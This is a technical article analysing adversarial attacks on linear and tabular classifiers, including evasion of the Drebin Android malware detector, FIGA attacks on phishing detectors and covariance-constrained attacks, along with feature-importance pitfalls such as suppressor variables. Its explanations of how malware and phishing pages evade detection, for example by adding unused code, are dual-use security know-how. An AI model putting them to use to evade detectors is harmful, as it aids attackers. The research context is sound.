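Some changes are impossible or far too costly. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, gives blood group and date of birth as examples. Attacks usually mask such features, which means changing only the others. Masking a feature is the same as giving it an infinite cost. For a linear model, the forecaster can remove the masked features from the list of coefficients and rank the rest as before, although the attacker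 will have to change the remaining features more.

Categories need a different adjustment. A model often represents a category such as type of employment with one yes-or-no column per type. An applicant who changes type switches one column off and another on, so the logit changes by the difference between the two weights. A forecaster should rank these differences rather than the individual weights. Dyrmishi and colleagues also warn that norms measure only numerical closeness in such data. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters one feature, but it describes a different applicant, whom a lender might rightly refuse. Rules can also tie features together. For example, a total debt must equal the sum of its parts.

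### Drebin and changes that go only one way

An attacker trying to evade Drebin, an Android malware detector, can change most features in only one direction. Drebin examines an app's files without running the app. According to Melis and colleagues, four of its eight groups of features come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and requests permissions, and the other four come from the compiled code and include network addresses and calls to sensitive functions. Drebin adds the weights of the features present in the app to a constant and labels the app malware if the resulting score is zero or more. The model is a linear support vector machine, so the score is not a log-odds, but the attacker's arithmetic is the same as for logistic regression.

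Adding a feature is safer for the attacker than removing one, which can break the app's malicious function. An extra permission in the manifest does not affect what the app already does, and extra code can go where it never runs, such as after a return instruction. Melis and colleagues therefore let the attacker add features, changing a 0 to a 1, but not remove them.

Under this restriction, the attacker cannot change features already in the app, whatever their weights. Adding a feature helps only if its weight is negative. If every addition takes the same effort, the attacker should add the absent features with negative weights, starting with the most negative, until the score drops below zero.

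Take a small detector with five features and an intercept of −2.4, and an app that has the first three.

| Feature | Weight | Present in the app? | Change in score if switched | Can the attacker switch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | Yes | −2.0 | No |
| 2 | 1.0 | Yes | −1.0 | No |
| 3 | 0.5 | Yes | −0.5 | No |
| 4 | −0.4 | No | −0.4 | Yes |
| 5 | −0.9 | No | −0.9 | Yes |

The score is 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 − 2.4 = 1.1, so the detector labels the app malware. Adding feature 5 lowers the score to 0.2, which is not enough to change the label. Adding feature 4 as well lowers it to −0.2, so the detector labels the app benign. An attacker who could also remove features would only need to remove feature 1.

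Drebin's explanation for this app would list features 1, 2 and 3, because it covers only features that are present. The attacker changes only features 4 and 5, which are absent. Contributions don't predict these changes either, because an absent feature contributes zero. The full list of coefficients still predicts the attack exactly if the forecaster looks for the most negative weights among the absent features.

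An addition-only attack can also fail, however large the budget. In the example, adding the two absent features lowers the score by at most 1.3, so an app that lacks the same two features but starts with a score of 1.3 or more cannot evade the detector. Attackers of Drebin can add far more features, and Melis and colleagues cite earlier work in which a negligible number of additions was enough to evade it.

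They also point out that a defender could discard features found only in code that never runs. If feature 5 came from such code, the attacker would have only feature 4 left, and the score would stop at 0.7. To do better, the attacker would have to alter code that does run, and do so without breaking the app. The defender can thus change which features an attack uses without changing any coefficients.

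### Sparing important features or targeting them

LowProFool, a 2019 attack on tabular data (records with named columns, such as loan applications), penalises changes to important features more heavily, because a person may check the altered record and will look hardest at those features. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, describe this importance as the judgement of domain experts. The formula that He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) give in *TabAttackBench* instead uses the absolute value of a correlation coefficient, v_j. The attacker looks for the perturbation that changes the prediction with the smallest norm of v_jδ_j, where δ_j is the change to feature j.

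With the L2 norm, the penalty for moving a feature of importance v_j by δ_j is v_j²δ_j². On a linear model, each feature then moves in proportion to w_j/v_j². Suppose that in the running example the three values of v_j are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15, in proportion to the absolute weights. The perturbation that reaches the boundary is then (−0.292, 0.583, −1.167). Feature 3 moves four times as far as feature 1, the reverse of the ordinary L2 attack. Correlations need not be proportional to the weights, however. A feature with a sizeable weight and a correlation near zero would carry almost no penalty, and the attack would rely on it almost entirely.

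Sparing the influential features makes the perturbation larger. In this example its Euclidean length is 1.34, against 0.76 for the ordinary L2 attack. This may partly explain why LowProFool did poorly in an earlier study by He's team, *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), which compared it with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the optimisation-based Carlini–Wagner attack on models that included a logistic regression. Of the three attacks without a fixed budget (LowProFool, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner), LowProFool made the most conspicuous changes by the study's measures. It also tended to make larger changes than the other two to features whose values normally vary little.

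In *Feature Importance Guided Attack*, Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021) present FIGA, an attack that changes the features most important to a detector. They reject the idea that an attacker should change only the less important ones. They apply FIGA mainly to phishing, where the victim sees the web page but not its feature values. The victim doesn't notice hidden links or text, however much weight the detector gives them, so a feature's importance doesn't make it harder for the attacker to change.

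In FIGA, the attacker ranks the features from labelled data, without using the target model's weights. The ranking can use information gain, for example, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the class. The attacker then moves each of the top n features in the direction from the average phishing page to the average legitimate page. With all features scaled from 0 to 1, the total change is a fraction ε of the sum of the page's feature values, split equally among the n features. An attacker who knew the weights of a linear model and had to make n equal changes would choose the n features with the largest absolute weights on that scale, so FIGA's ranking is a substitute for ranking by those weights.

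Gressel and colleagues tested the attack on a dataset of about 349,000 web pages with 52 features. Their logistic regression caught 90.6 per cent of phishing pages before the attack and none after an attack with n = 6 and ε = 0.246. These settings were the best of up to 13,000 combinations, so the result shows what the attack can do after tuning. Changing a single feature was also enough to evade the logistic regression when ε was large enough, and all five ranking methods worked equally well against it. This is good evidence that an attacker can succeed by changing features that rank highly in the data, but weak evidence that the exact ranking matters for a linear model. The three tree-based models were harder to evade and needed an ε of 4, the largest value tried.

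These attacks edited feature values directly, which a real phisher cannot do. The team then altered 10,000 phishing pages by only adding to them, as in the attacks on Drebin, so that they looked the same as the originals. Even additions have side effects, since adding a script tag also increases the amount of text in the page. The paper gives two figures for the average success rate of these pages, 13.05 per cent in the abstract and 52 per cent in the introduction. Both are far below the 94 per cent average for direct edits, and Gressel and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the features they could not change.

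LowProFool and FIGA use similar measures of importance but give opposite forecasts because they assume different costs. LowProFool's assumption is more natural where a loan officer reads every field, but the method is of limited use if many fields are categories. Gressel and colleagues note that it drops features whose categories have no order, and *Tabular Bench*, a benchmark of deep models for tabular data, cites it as an attack that disregards constraints on feature types.

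### What TabAttackBench found

*TabAttackBench* includes neither LowProFool nor FIGA. It tests FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM, a close relative of PGD) against a logistic regression and three neural networks on eleven datasets. It scales every numerical feature from 0 to 1 and weights changes to all features equally, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic for tabular data. The results therefore show how attacks behave on such data under equal weighting, but they cannot settle whether a real attacker would spare or target important features.

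On the eight datasets with only numerical features, logistic regression was consistently the most vulnerable of the four models. He et al. suggest that linear boundaries may be easier to exploit. The attack success rate often jumped at a particular budget. This is consistent with FGSM shifting all the logits of a class by the same amount, so that inputs with similar logits cross the boundary together.

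He and colleagues also found that the L∞ attacks on logistic regression generally produced examples further from the originals, in Euclidean distance, than attacks on the other models did. They suggest that a linear boundary may take a larger perturbation to cross, but this is hard to reconcile with logistic regression's greater vulnerability. A simpler explanation is that FGSM always uses its full perturbation budget, even when a smaller change would be enough. On an electricity price dataset, the L∞ examples for logistic regression lay about 0.89 from the originals, while DeepFool's lay 0.10 away.

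On the numerical datasets, the L∞ attacks typically changed 80 to 100 per cent of the features, and DeepFool changed between 17 and 80 per cent. He and colleagues conclude that L2 attacks select subsets of features. This conclusion needs care for logistic regression, because DeepFool's formula changes every feature with a nonzero weight. The lower counts could arise if the software treated very small changes as zero, or if the average included inputs that the attack left unchanged. Counting changed features is therefore a poor test of the coefficients here, and comparing the sizes of the changes with the weights would be better.

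Three of the datasets contain categories, which He and colleagues split into yes-or-no columns. On logistic regression, the L∞ attacks changed 40 to 52 per cent of these columns, although nearly all presumably have nonzero weights. This could be because a column at 0 can only rise and a column at 1 can only fall. If the signs of the weights are evenly mixed, about half of the changes point outside the permitted range and have no effect. A column's current value and the sign of its coefficient together predict whether it moves. Changes within the range may still be impossible in practice, because any budget below 1 leaves a yes-or-no column at a fraction that no real record contains.

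## Why can coefficients mislead about importance when features are correlated?

A coefficient measures how much the score changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, but people often read coefficients to learn which features differ between the classes. When features are correlated, a feature that doesn't differ at all can have one of the largest coefficients, even in the best possible model with unlimited training data. Limited data adds a further problem, because many ways of dividing the weight among correlated features then fit almost equally well.

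### The weights when the distribution is known

Suppose the features follow a normal distribution in each class, with means μ₊ in the positive class and μ₋ in the negative class, and the same covariance matrix Σ within both. The log-odds of the positive class are the difference between the two log densities, plus a constant that depends on how common each class is. Each log density contains the term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x. Because the classes share Σ, this term cancels, and the rest is linear in x:

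logit = (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹x + b.

The best possible classifier therefore has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

and a logistic regression without regularisation approaches them as its training set grows. If the features are uncorrelated, each weight is the feature's difference in means divided by its variance. The weight then has the same sign as the difference, and a feature with no difference gets no weight. With correlated features, both of these rules can fail.

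### A large weight on an uninformative feature

Let s be a signal with variance 1 and a mean of 0.5 in the positive class and −0.5 in the negative class. Let d be noise with mean zero and variance 1, independent of the signal and the class. The classifier receives x_1 = s + d and x_2 = d. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) use this construction in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*.

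Within each class, x_1 has variance 2, x_2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The class means differ by 1 in x_1 and are equal in x_2. The rows of Σ⁻¹ are (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the weights are (1, −1). If the classes are equally common, the logit is x_1 − x_2, which equals s because subtracting x_2 removes the noise from x_1.

| Features available | Best weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
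| x_1 only | 0.5 | 64% |
| x_2 only | 0 | 50% |
| Both | 1 and −1 | 69% |

The two weights are equal in size, although x_2 has the same distribution in both classes and so is useless on its own. Statisticians call x_2 a suppressor variable, which is a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better by adjusting for age, and age gets a non-zero weight.

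Keeping only the largest weights does not reliably remove suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (XAI means explainable AI) that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. In their two-feature model, this depends on the units, and standardising both features always gives the suppressor the smaller coefficient. With three features, the suppressor can have the largest coefficient in absolute value even after standardising. Suppose two features each equal s + 2d plus separate noise of variance 1, and the third, the suppressor, is d. The best weights are 1/3, 1/3 and −4/3, and the standardised coefficients are 0.83, 0.83 and −1.33.

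### A weight with the wrong sign

An informative feature can also have a weight whose sign seems to contradict the data. Take two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95 within each class. In the positive class, the mean of feature 1 is higher by 1.1 and the mean of feature 2 by 0.85. The formula gives

w_1 = (1.1 − 0.95 × 0.85)/(1 − 0.95²) = 3,

w_2 = (0.85 − 0.95 × 1.1)/(1 − 0.95²) = −2.

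Someone who read only the weights might conclude that high values of feature 2 are typical of the negative class, when they are actually typical of the positive class. In a model trained on feature 2 alone, its weight would be 0.85.

The coefficient of feature 2 is negative because, among inputs with the same value of feature 1, feature 2 is lower on average in the positive class. Given the correlation, a difference of 1.1 in feature 1 would normally go with a difference of 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 in feature 2. The actual difference is 0.85, which is 0.195 lower. Dividing −0.195 by 0.0975, the variance that remains in feature 2 once feature 1 is known, gives −2.

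The sign of a weight depends on the correlation as well as on the class differences. With the same means and a correlation below about 0.77, both weights would be positive. Adding feature 2, which has the negative weight, raises accuracy from 71 per cent with feature 1 alone to 74 per cent.

### The activation pattern

In a 2014 paper in the journal *NeuroImage*, Haufe and colleagues proposed a way to convert a linear model's weights into a description of the data. As Gjølbye and colleagues explain, the weights run "backward", from the features to an estimate of the signal. The proposal is to run the model forward instead and ask how each feature varies with the estimated signal. For a model with one score, the answer is the activation pattern, the covariance of each feature with the score:

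a = Σw.

In the suppressor example, the rows of Σ are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so a = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), and the suppressor's entry is zero. The best classifier of two such classes has weights Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Multiplying these by Σ gives μ₊ − μ₋, so the activation pattern is the list of differences in means. In the sign-reversal example it is (1.1, 0.85), and both entries are positive. Calculating Σ from the two classes pooled together would multiply every entry of a by the same positive factor, which leaves zeros and signs unchanged.

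In the running example, with a correlation of 0.8 between features 1 and 3, the activation pattern is (2.4, −1, 2.1). The third entry is the same 2.1 by which the expected logit rises when feature 3 is one standard deviation above average.

The pattern describes the relation between features and classes only if the model is close to the best one. Suppose that the model in the suppressor example has weights (1, 0). Its pattern is (2, 1), because its score still contains the noise d. The pattern therefore has a nonzero value for x_2, even though the model does not use x_2 and x_2 is unrelated to the class. Regularisation can cause a milder version of the same error by making the model subtract too little noise. With weights of (1, −0.8), the pattern is (1.2, 0.2).

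### How explanation methods treat suppressors

Wilming and colleagues derived what common explanation methods report for a classifier with one informative feature and one suppressor. Most of them credit the suppressor whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. The example with weights (1, −1) shows how this happens:

- The input gradient is the weight vector itself. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs near one input, gives approximately proportional values.
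- Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs after someone shuffles one feature's values among the inputs. Shuffling x_2 lowers the accuracy from 69 to 61 per cent, because the model then subtracts the noise of a different input.
- The interventional Shapley value of x_2 is its contribution, −x_2.
- The observational Shapley value is also non-zero for most inputs. Learning x_2 first does not change the expected score. But in half of the possible orders x_1 comes first, and learning x_2 then shows how much of x_1 was noise.

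The activation pattern and a few other methods gave the suppressor an importance of exactly zero. One of these methods plots the average score of the inputs that share a given value of a feature, and the plot for the suppressor is flat. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use the correlations in the training data. But using the correlations isn't enough, since the observational Shapley value also uses them and gives the suppressor a nonzero importance.

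An overlapping team had earlier tested the methods on fitted models. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected patches in the upper left and lower left corners, while a random distractor, unrelated to the class, affected the upper left and upper right. Pixels in the upper right therefore carried no information about the class, but a model could use them to remove the distractor from the upper left. The team created 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained unregularised logistic regressions on 800 images from each dataset.

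They scored each method by how well it ranked the class-related pixels above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right and the activation pattern scored close to 1, but LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6. The coefficients gave substantial weight to the upper right corner. Permutation importance rated that corner well above the lower left, which contained signal and no distractor.

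These scores measure how well a method recovers a property of the data. The "correct" pixels are the ones the class affects, regardless of how the fitted model uses them, so a method could score well without using the model. The experiment is good evidence that pixels unrelated to the class can get large weights, but it does not show that the weights describe the classifier incorrectly.

Gjølbye and colleagues extended the activation pattern to nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the model linearly around one input and then converts the approximation's weights using the covariance of nearby training data. They tested it on two kinds of neural network, not on linear classifiers, using synthetic images and brain scans with artificial lesions. It generally located the class-related regions better than other explanation methods did. Results were mixed for shapes that moved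 and rotated against correlated noise, where two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better without using the model. They also tuned every method's settings against the known answers, which a user with real data would not have.

### Two meanings of importance

Part of the dispute is about what "importance" means. Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence a model from features related to the outcome. In a linear model, the influential features are those with non-zero coefficients. In the suppressor example, both features influence the model, but only x_1 is related to the class. Wilming and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important in an explanation only if it is related to the outcome.

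A defender of coefficients can reply that they correctly show what the model uses. With x_1 fixed, raising x_2 by one unit lowers the logit by exactly 1. If the sensor that measures x_2 fails, the model becomes less accurate. An engineer maintaining the system needs to know this, and an explanation that gave x_2 zero importance would hide it.

Haufe and colleagues answer that people rarely want to know only which features the model uses. A doctor may check whether the important features match medical knowledge, a scientist may look among them for causes of a disease, and a bank may advise an applicant to change one of them. They argue that all these uses assume a relation between the feature and the outcome. They therefore propose the "statistical association property" as a minimum requirement, under which a method may give a feature non-zero importance only if that feature, taken alone,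 is statistically related to the outcome.

Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all. In their example, one feature is x_1 = y − x_2, where y is the outcome and x_2, the suppressor, is independent of y. A model with weights (1, 1) recovers y exactly, so its output is unrelated to x_2 across the data. They conclude that intervening on x_2 would not affect the output. This is right if the intervention changes the underlying quantity, because x_1 then moves in the opposite direction and the two changes cancel. But an attacker might edit only the recorded value of x_2, which would leave x_1 unchanged and change the output.

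The same distinction matters in an audit for discrimination. Suppose a hiring model has a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using a relation between sex and past hiring decisions, or the weight may remove a difference in test scores between men and women that is unrelated to job performance. An auditor cannot tell which from the coefficient alone, and requiring a weight of zero could make the model less fair in the second case.

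The proposed requirement does not fully define importance either. Both features in the sign-reversal example meet it because they are related to the class, but a reader could still misinterpret the weight of −2. In some nonlinear problems, the requirement also excludes features that matter. If the class depends only on whether two independent signals have the same sign, each signal alone can be unrelated to the class even though together they determine it.

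### Variance inflation

The examples so far used the true means and covariances. In practice, the weights are estimates from a sample, and correlation between features makes these estimates less precise. The effect is easiest to derive for linear regression.

Take n observations of two standardised features with correlation r, and an outcome with noise variance σ². The least-squares coefficients have the covariance matrix σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the table of feature values. Since XᵀX is n times the correlation matrix, each coefficient has variance

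σ²/(n(1 − r²)).

The factor 1/(1 − r²) is the variance inflation factor. At a correlation of 0.95 it is about 10, so a coefficient's standard error is 3.2 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated features, and reaching the same precision takes about ten times as much data. With more than two features, r² becomes the share of a feature's variance that the other features explain. In logistic regression the formula is only approximate, because observations with probabilities near one half get more weight.

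The errors in the two coefficients tend to cancel when the coefficients are added. Their sum has variance 2σ²/(n(1 + r)), while their difference has variance 2σ²/(n(1 − r)). At a correlation r of 0.95, the variance of the difference is 39 times that of the sum. The data determine the combined weight of the two features fairly well but provide little information about how to divide it between them.

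The inflation factor is exact for the Gaussian classifier with a known Σ. Suppose both features in the sign-reversal example had a mean difference of 1.1, so that they were equally informative and each had a true weight of 0.56. With 50 training inputs per class, each weight would have a standard error of 0.64, and one of the two features would get a negative weight in about 38 per cent of training sets. If the features were uncorrelated and had the same true weights, this would happen in about 0.5 per cent.

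A surprising sign is therefore sometimes due to chance in the sample, but the −2 in the original example is not, because more data makes its negative sign more certain. An analyst with 10 inputs per class would find a positive weight instead about 8 per cent of the time, and an analyst with 50 per class would find one about 0.1 per cent of the time.

Regularisation reduces the variance, but it also changes the weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. A similar adjustment for the Gaussian classifier adds a constant λ to each diagonal entry of Σ before inverting it. In the sign-reversal example, with the true means and covariances, this gives:

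| λ | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and −2 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 1.31 and −0.36 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 and 0.17 | 70% |

The second weight turns positive once λ exceeds about 0.23. Accuracy falls by only four percentage points across the table, but the weights change greatly. Two analysts could therefore train classifiers of similar accuracy on the same data and disagree about whether feature 2 raises or lowers the score.

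### Copied features

If x_2 is an exact copy of x_1, the score depends only on (w_1 + w_2)x_1. The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) then give identical predictions for every input in which the two columns agree. No amount of data can distinguish between these models, so the training method alone determines how the weight is split between the two features.

Ridge splits the weight equally, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. Lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, does not determine a single split. If the total is 1, the splits (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) all have a penalty of 1, and the choice among them depends on software details, such as the order in which the software updates the features. Lasso rules out (3, −2), whose penalty is 5.

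Splitting weight equally among correlated features can change their ranking. If a dataset contains three copies of feature 1 from the running example, ridge divides its weight of 2 into three weights of about 0.67. Each copy then ranks below feature 2, whose weight is −1, when features are ranked by absolute value, although the three copies together affect the score as much as feature 1 did alone.

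The result changes again if the copy is in a different unit. Suppose x_2 = 2x_1, as when x_1 counts pairs of shoes and x_2 counts single shoes. The same weight then has twice the effect on the score when placed on x_2 instead of x_1, for the same penalty. Lasso therefore puts all the weight on x_2, while ridge gives x_2 twice the weight of x_1.

### Rankings that change on retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), who are independent researchers, argue in the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. A stable ranking is the same for every model the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

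The proof takes four lines. Suppose one training run gives feature A more importance than feature B, and another run does the opposite. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say A. If the ranking is stable, it also puts A first for the second model, which makes it unfaithful to that model. The team verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

The result applies only where two runs disagree, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from that premise. Caraker and colleagues argue that disagreement is unavoidable when correlated features play interchangeable roles and training involves chance, but they list exceptions, including a deterministic procedure that produces a single model. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty falls under this exception because its objective has only one minimum. Retraining on the same data therefore gives the same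 coefficients, as long as the software runs to completion. The ranking can still change with a new sample because of variance inflation.

The preprint also surveys 77 public datasets. For each, the team trained 20 models that differed only in their random seeds and ranked the features by Shapley values. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value changed order in more than 10 per cent of the models. By this test, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable. The rate was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for those with 20 or more.

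All the models in the survey were gradient-boosted decision trees built with XGBoost, so the 68 per cent does not estimate how often the coefficients of linear models change order. When the team turned off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, 50 models with different seeds gave identical rankings.

Caraker and colleagues call 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. They give the survey's statistical power as 60 per cent in one place and 32 per cent in another. The test can also overcount, because one unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count. A pair whose true rate of changing order is 5 per cent of models would exceed the threshold about 8 per cent of the time by chance, and a dataset with many features can have hundreds of correlated pairs. This may explain some of the gap between small and large datasets.

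Individual cases show that correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, measures of the perimeter and area of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped order in 48 per cent of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped order in 2 per cent. In a set of 32,581 loans from LendingClub, none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

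The proposed remedy is to train many models, average their importance scores and report ties where features are interchangeable. In simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced changes in feature order to below 1 per cent. For the breast cancer pair, the figure was still 30 per cent with 25 models and fell to zero with 50. The zero is weak evidence because the team had trained only 50 models, so averaging all of them can produce only one ranking.

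Lasso often drops one of two correlated features when that feature adds little information beyond the other, but correlation alone does not make it do so. The preprint's claim that lasso selects exactly one feature from each correlated group and sets the others to zero, at any positive correlation, is therefore too strong. Suppose the outcome is x_1 + x_2 plus independent noise, both features have variance 1, and their correlation is r. If lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus λ(|w_1| + |w_2|), then with plentiful data it gives both features the weight 1 − λ/(1 + r), provided that λ is less than 1 + r. With r = 0.95 and λ = 0.39, both weights are 0.8.

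## Does correlation between features change what the attacker does?

Correlation between features affects the weights a model learns, but after training the logit is still w·x + b. Whether correlation affects an attack depends on how the attacker can change the input. An attacker who can type any value into any field can ignore correlation, but one who needs the altered record to look ordinary, or who can only alter a record by changing the facts behind it, has to take it into account.

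### Editing each feature separately

When an attacker can set every feature independently, as a fraudster can by inventing the figures on a loan application, the attack formulas contain the weights, the norm and the logit, but not the feature covariance Σ.

In the suppressor example, x_1 is signal plus noise, x_2 is the noise alone, and the weights are (1, −1). For an input with a logit of 1, the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is (−0.5, 0.5). The L∞ attack is the same, and an L1 attacker can use either feature. The L2 and L∞ attacks change x_2 as much as x_1, even though x_2 alone carries no information about the class, because raising x_2 makes the model subtract noise that is not in x_1. An attacker who changed only x_1 would have to lower it by 1, making the perturbation 41 per cent longer in L2 norm.

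The coefficient of x_2 therefore exactly predicts what this attacker does to x_2, even though it is a misleading measure of how x_2 relates to the class. The activation pattern, (1, 0), correctly shows that x_2 is unrelated to the class, but it would wrongly predict that the attacker leaves x_2 unchanged.

Wilming and colleagues showed that a suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature, so an attacker with an L2 budget can even change the suppressor more.

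In the sign-reversal example, the weights are (3, −2) and the features have a correlation of 0.95. For an input with a logit of 1.6, the L2 attack changes the features by about (−0.37, 0.25). High values of feature 2 are more typical of the positive class, but the attacker raises feature 2 to get a negative classification.

### Mahalanobis distance

An attacker who edits features separately may produce a strange record. In a German credit dataset, for example, loan amount and duration have a correlation of 0.62. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* that a perturbation that treats all features alike would break this relationship.

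Mahalanobis distance measures a change relative to the usual variation and correlation in the data. The length of a perturbation δ is

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

For two standardised features with correlation r, the squared distance is

(δ_1² − 2rδ_1δ_2 + δ_2²)/(1 − r²).

At a correlation of 0.95, raising both features by one standard deviation gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives 40, even though both changes have the same Euclidean length. For uncorrelated standardised features, Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance are equal. Changing a feature's unit doesn't affect Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance matrix Σ rescales with it.

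The same formula, with x − μ in place of δ, measures how far an input lies from a class mean. Wilming and colleagues explain that the best classifier for two equally common, normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix chooses the class whose mean is nearer by this measure.

### The covariance-constrained attack

A covariance-constrained attack has a budget measured in Mahalanobis distance. To find the smallest such perturbation that brings a logit z to zero, minimise δᵀΣ⁻¹δ subject to w·δ = −z. At the minimum, the gradient of the squared distance, 2Σ⁻¹δ, must be a multiple of w. Otherwise the attacker could shorten the perturbation by sliding along the boundary, which does not change the logit. Multiplying by Σ shows that δ is a multiple of Σw, and the condition on the logit then gives

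δ = −zΣw/(wᵀΣw).

The vector Σw is the activation pattern, which is therefore an exact forecast for this attacker, just as w is for an L2 attacker.

The denominator, wᵀΣw, is the variance of the logit across the data, so the smallest Mahalanobis distance is |z| divided by the logit's standard deviation. If the features are normally distributed, δ is also the difference between the average input on the boundary and the average input with a logit of z, so the attacker changes each feature by the amount we would expect if we knew only that the logit had fallen by z.

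The table compares the two attacks, with squared Mahalanobis distances in brackets. The running example again has a correlation of 0.8 between features 1 and 3.

| Example | Weights | Logit | L2 attack | Covariance-constrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | (1, −1) | 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) [1.25] | (−1, 0) [1] |
| Sign reversal | (3, −2) | 1.6 | (−0.37, 0.25) [3.8] | (−1.1, −0.85) [1.6] |
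| Running example | (2, −1, 0.5) | 1.75 | (−0.67, 0.33, −0.17) [0.93] | (−0.61, 0.26, −0.54) [0.45] |

The attacker now leaves the suppressor unchanged. In the sign-reversal example, the attacker lowers feature 2 instead of raising it. Lowering feature 2 by 0.85 works against the attacker by raising the logit by 1.7, but lowering feature 1 by 1.1 more than offsets this by reducing the logit by 3.3. The attacker lowers both features because lowering feature 1 while raising feature 2 would be unusual in the data, and unusual changes use up more of this budget. The perturbation's Euclidean length is 1.39, about three times that of the L2 attack.

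When two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best classifier has coefficients w for which Σw equals the difference between the class means, so the attacker moves a positive input in the direction from the positive mean to the negative mean. Someone with labelled data but no access to the model could predict this direction from the class means alone.

With a worse model, the attacker may also move features that the model ignores. If the weights in the suppressor example were (1, 0), the covariance-constrained attack at a logit of 1 would change the features by (−1, −0.5). Lowering x_2 does not affect the score, but it keeps x_2 consistent with the lower x_1.

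Σw is also less sensitive than w to how training divides weight between correlated features. The three sign-reversal models below differ only in λ, the constant added to the diagonal of Σ to represent a ridge penalty.

| λ | Weights | Change in feature 2 per unit change in feature 1: L2 attack | Same ratio: covariance-constrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −2) | −0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | (1.31, −0.36) | −0.27 | 0.91 |
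| 0.5 | (0.63, 0.17) | 0.27 | 0.97 |

The L2 attacker moves the two features in opposite directions in the first two models and in the same direction in the third. The covariance-constrained attacker moves them in the same direction in all three. A surrogate with unreliable individual weights can therefore still predict the covariance-constrained attack fairly well, if the forecaster has a good estimate of Σ.

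The two attacks coincide when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, because Σw then points in the same direction as w. For two normally distributed classes, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes a classifier's vulnerability to the mismatch between Mahalanobis distance, which reflects how the data vary, and the L2 norm, which limits the attacker. In the sign-reversal example, the L2 attacker exploits this mismatch by moving the input in a direction in which real inputs differ little but the score changes quickly.

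On a logistic regression, an attacker can find the direction of the covariance-constrained attack by multiplying each gradient by Σ before taking the step. Erdemir and colleagues, who generate perturbations for neural networks, step along the gradient itself and shrink the whole perturbation if its Mahalanobis length exceeds the limit. Shrinking does not change the perturbation's direction, and the gradient of a logistic regression always lies along w, so an attacker who followed this procedure from the original input would end up with a multiple of w rather than Σw.

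### Why separate edits can be detected

In the sign-reversal example, the difference between the two features has a standard deviation of 0.32 within each class, and the L2 attack changes that difference by 0.62.

A defender can check for unusual combinations of values. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a Mahalanobis detector, which fits a normal distribution to each class in clean training data and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest class mean. That detector works on a neural network's internal features, but a defender with a linear model could apply the same test to the inputs.

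Suppose the class means in the sign-reversal example are (0.55, 0.425) and (−0.55, −0.425), and the attacker starts from (1.1, 0.85), which has a logit of 1.6. If the L2 attacker stops on the boundary, 27 per cent of genuine inputs lie at least as far from their own class mean as the altered input. A detector that flags the most unusual 5 per cent of inputs would miss it. If the attacker continues to a logit of −1.6 for a safer margin, the figure falls to 1 per cent, and the detector flags the input. For the covariance-constrained attacker, the figure is 82 per cent in both cases. The L2 attacker's changes are therefore easier to detect the further it pushes the score.

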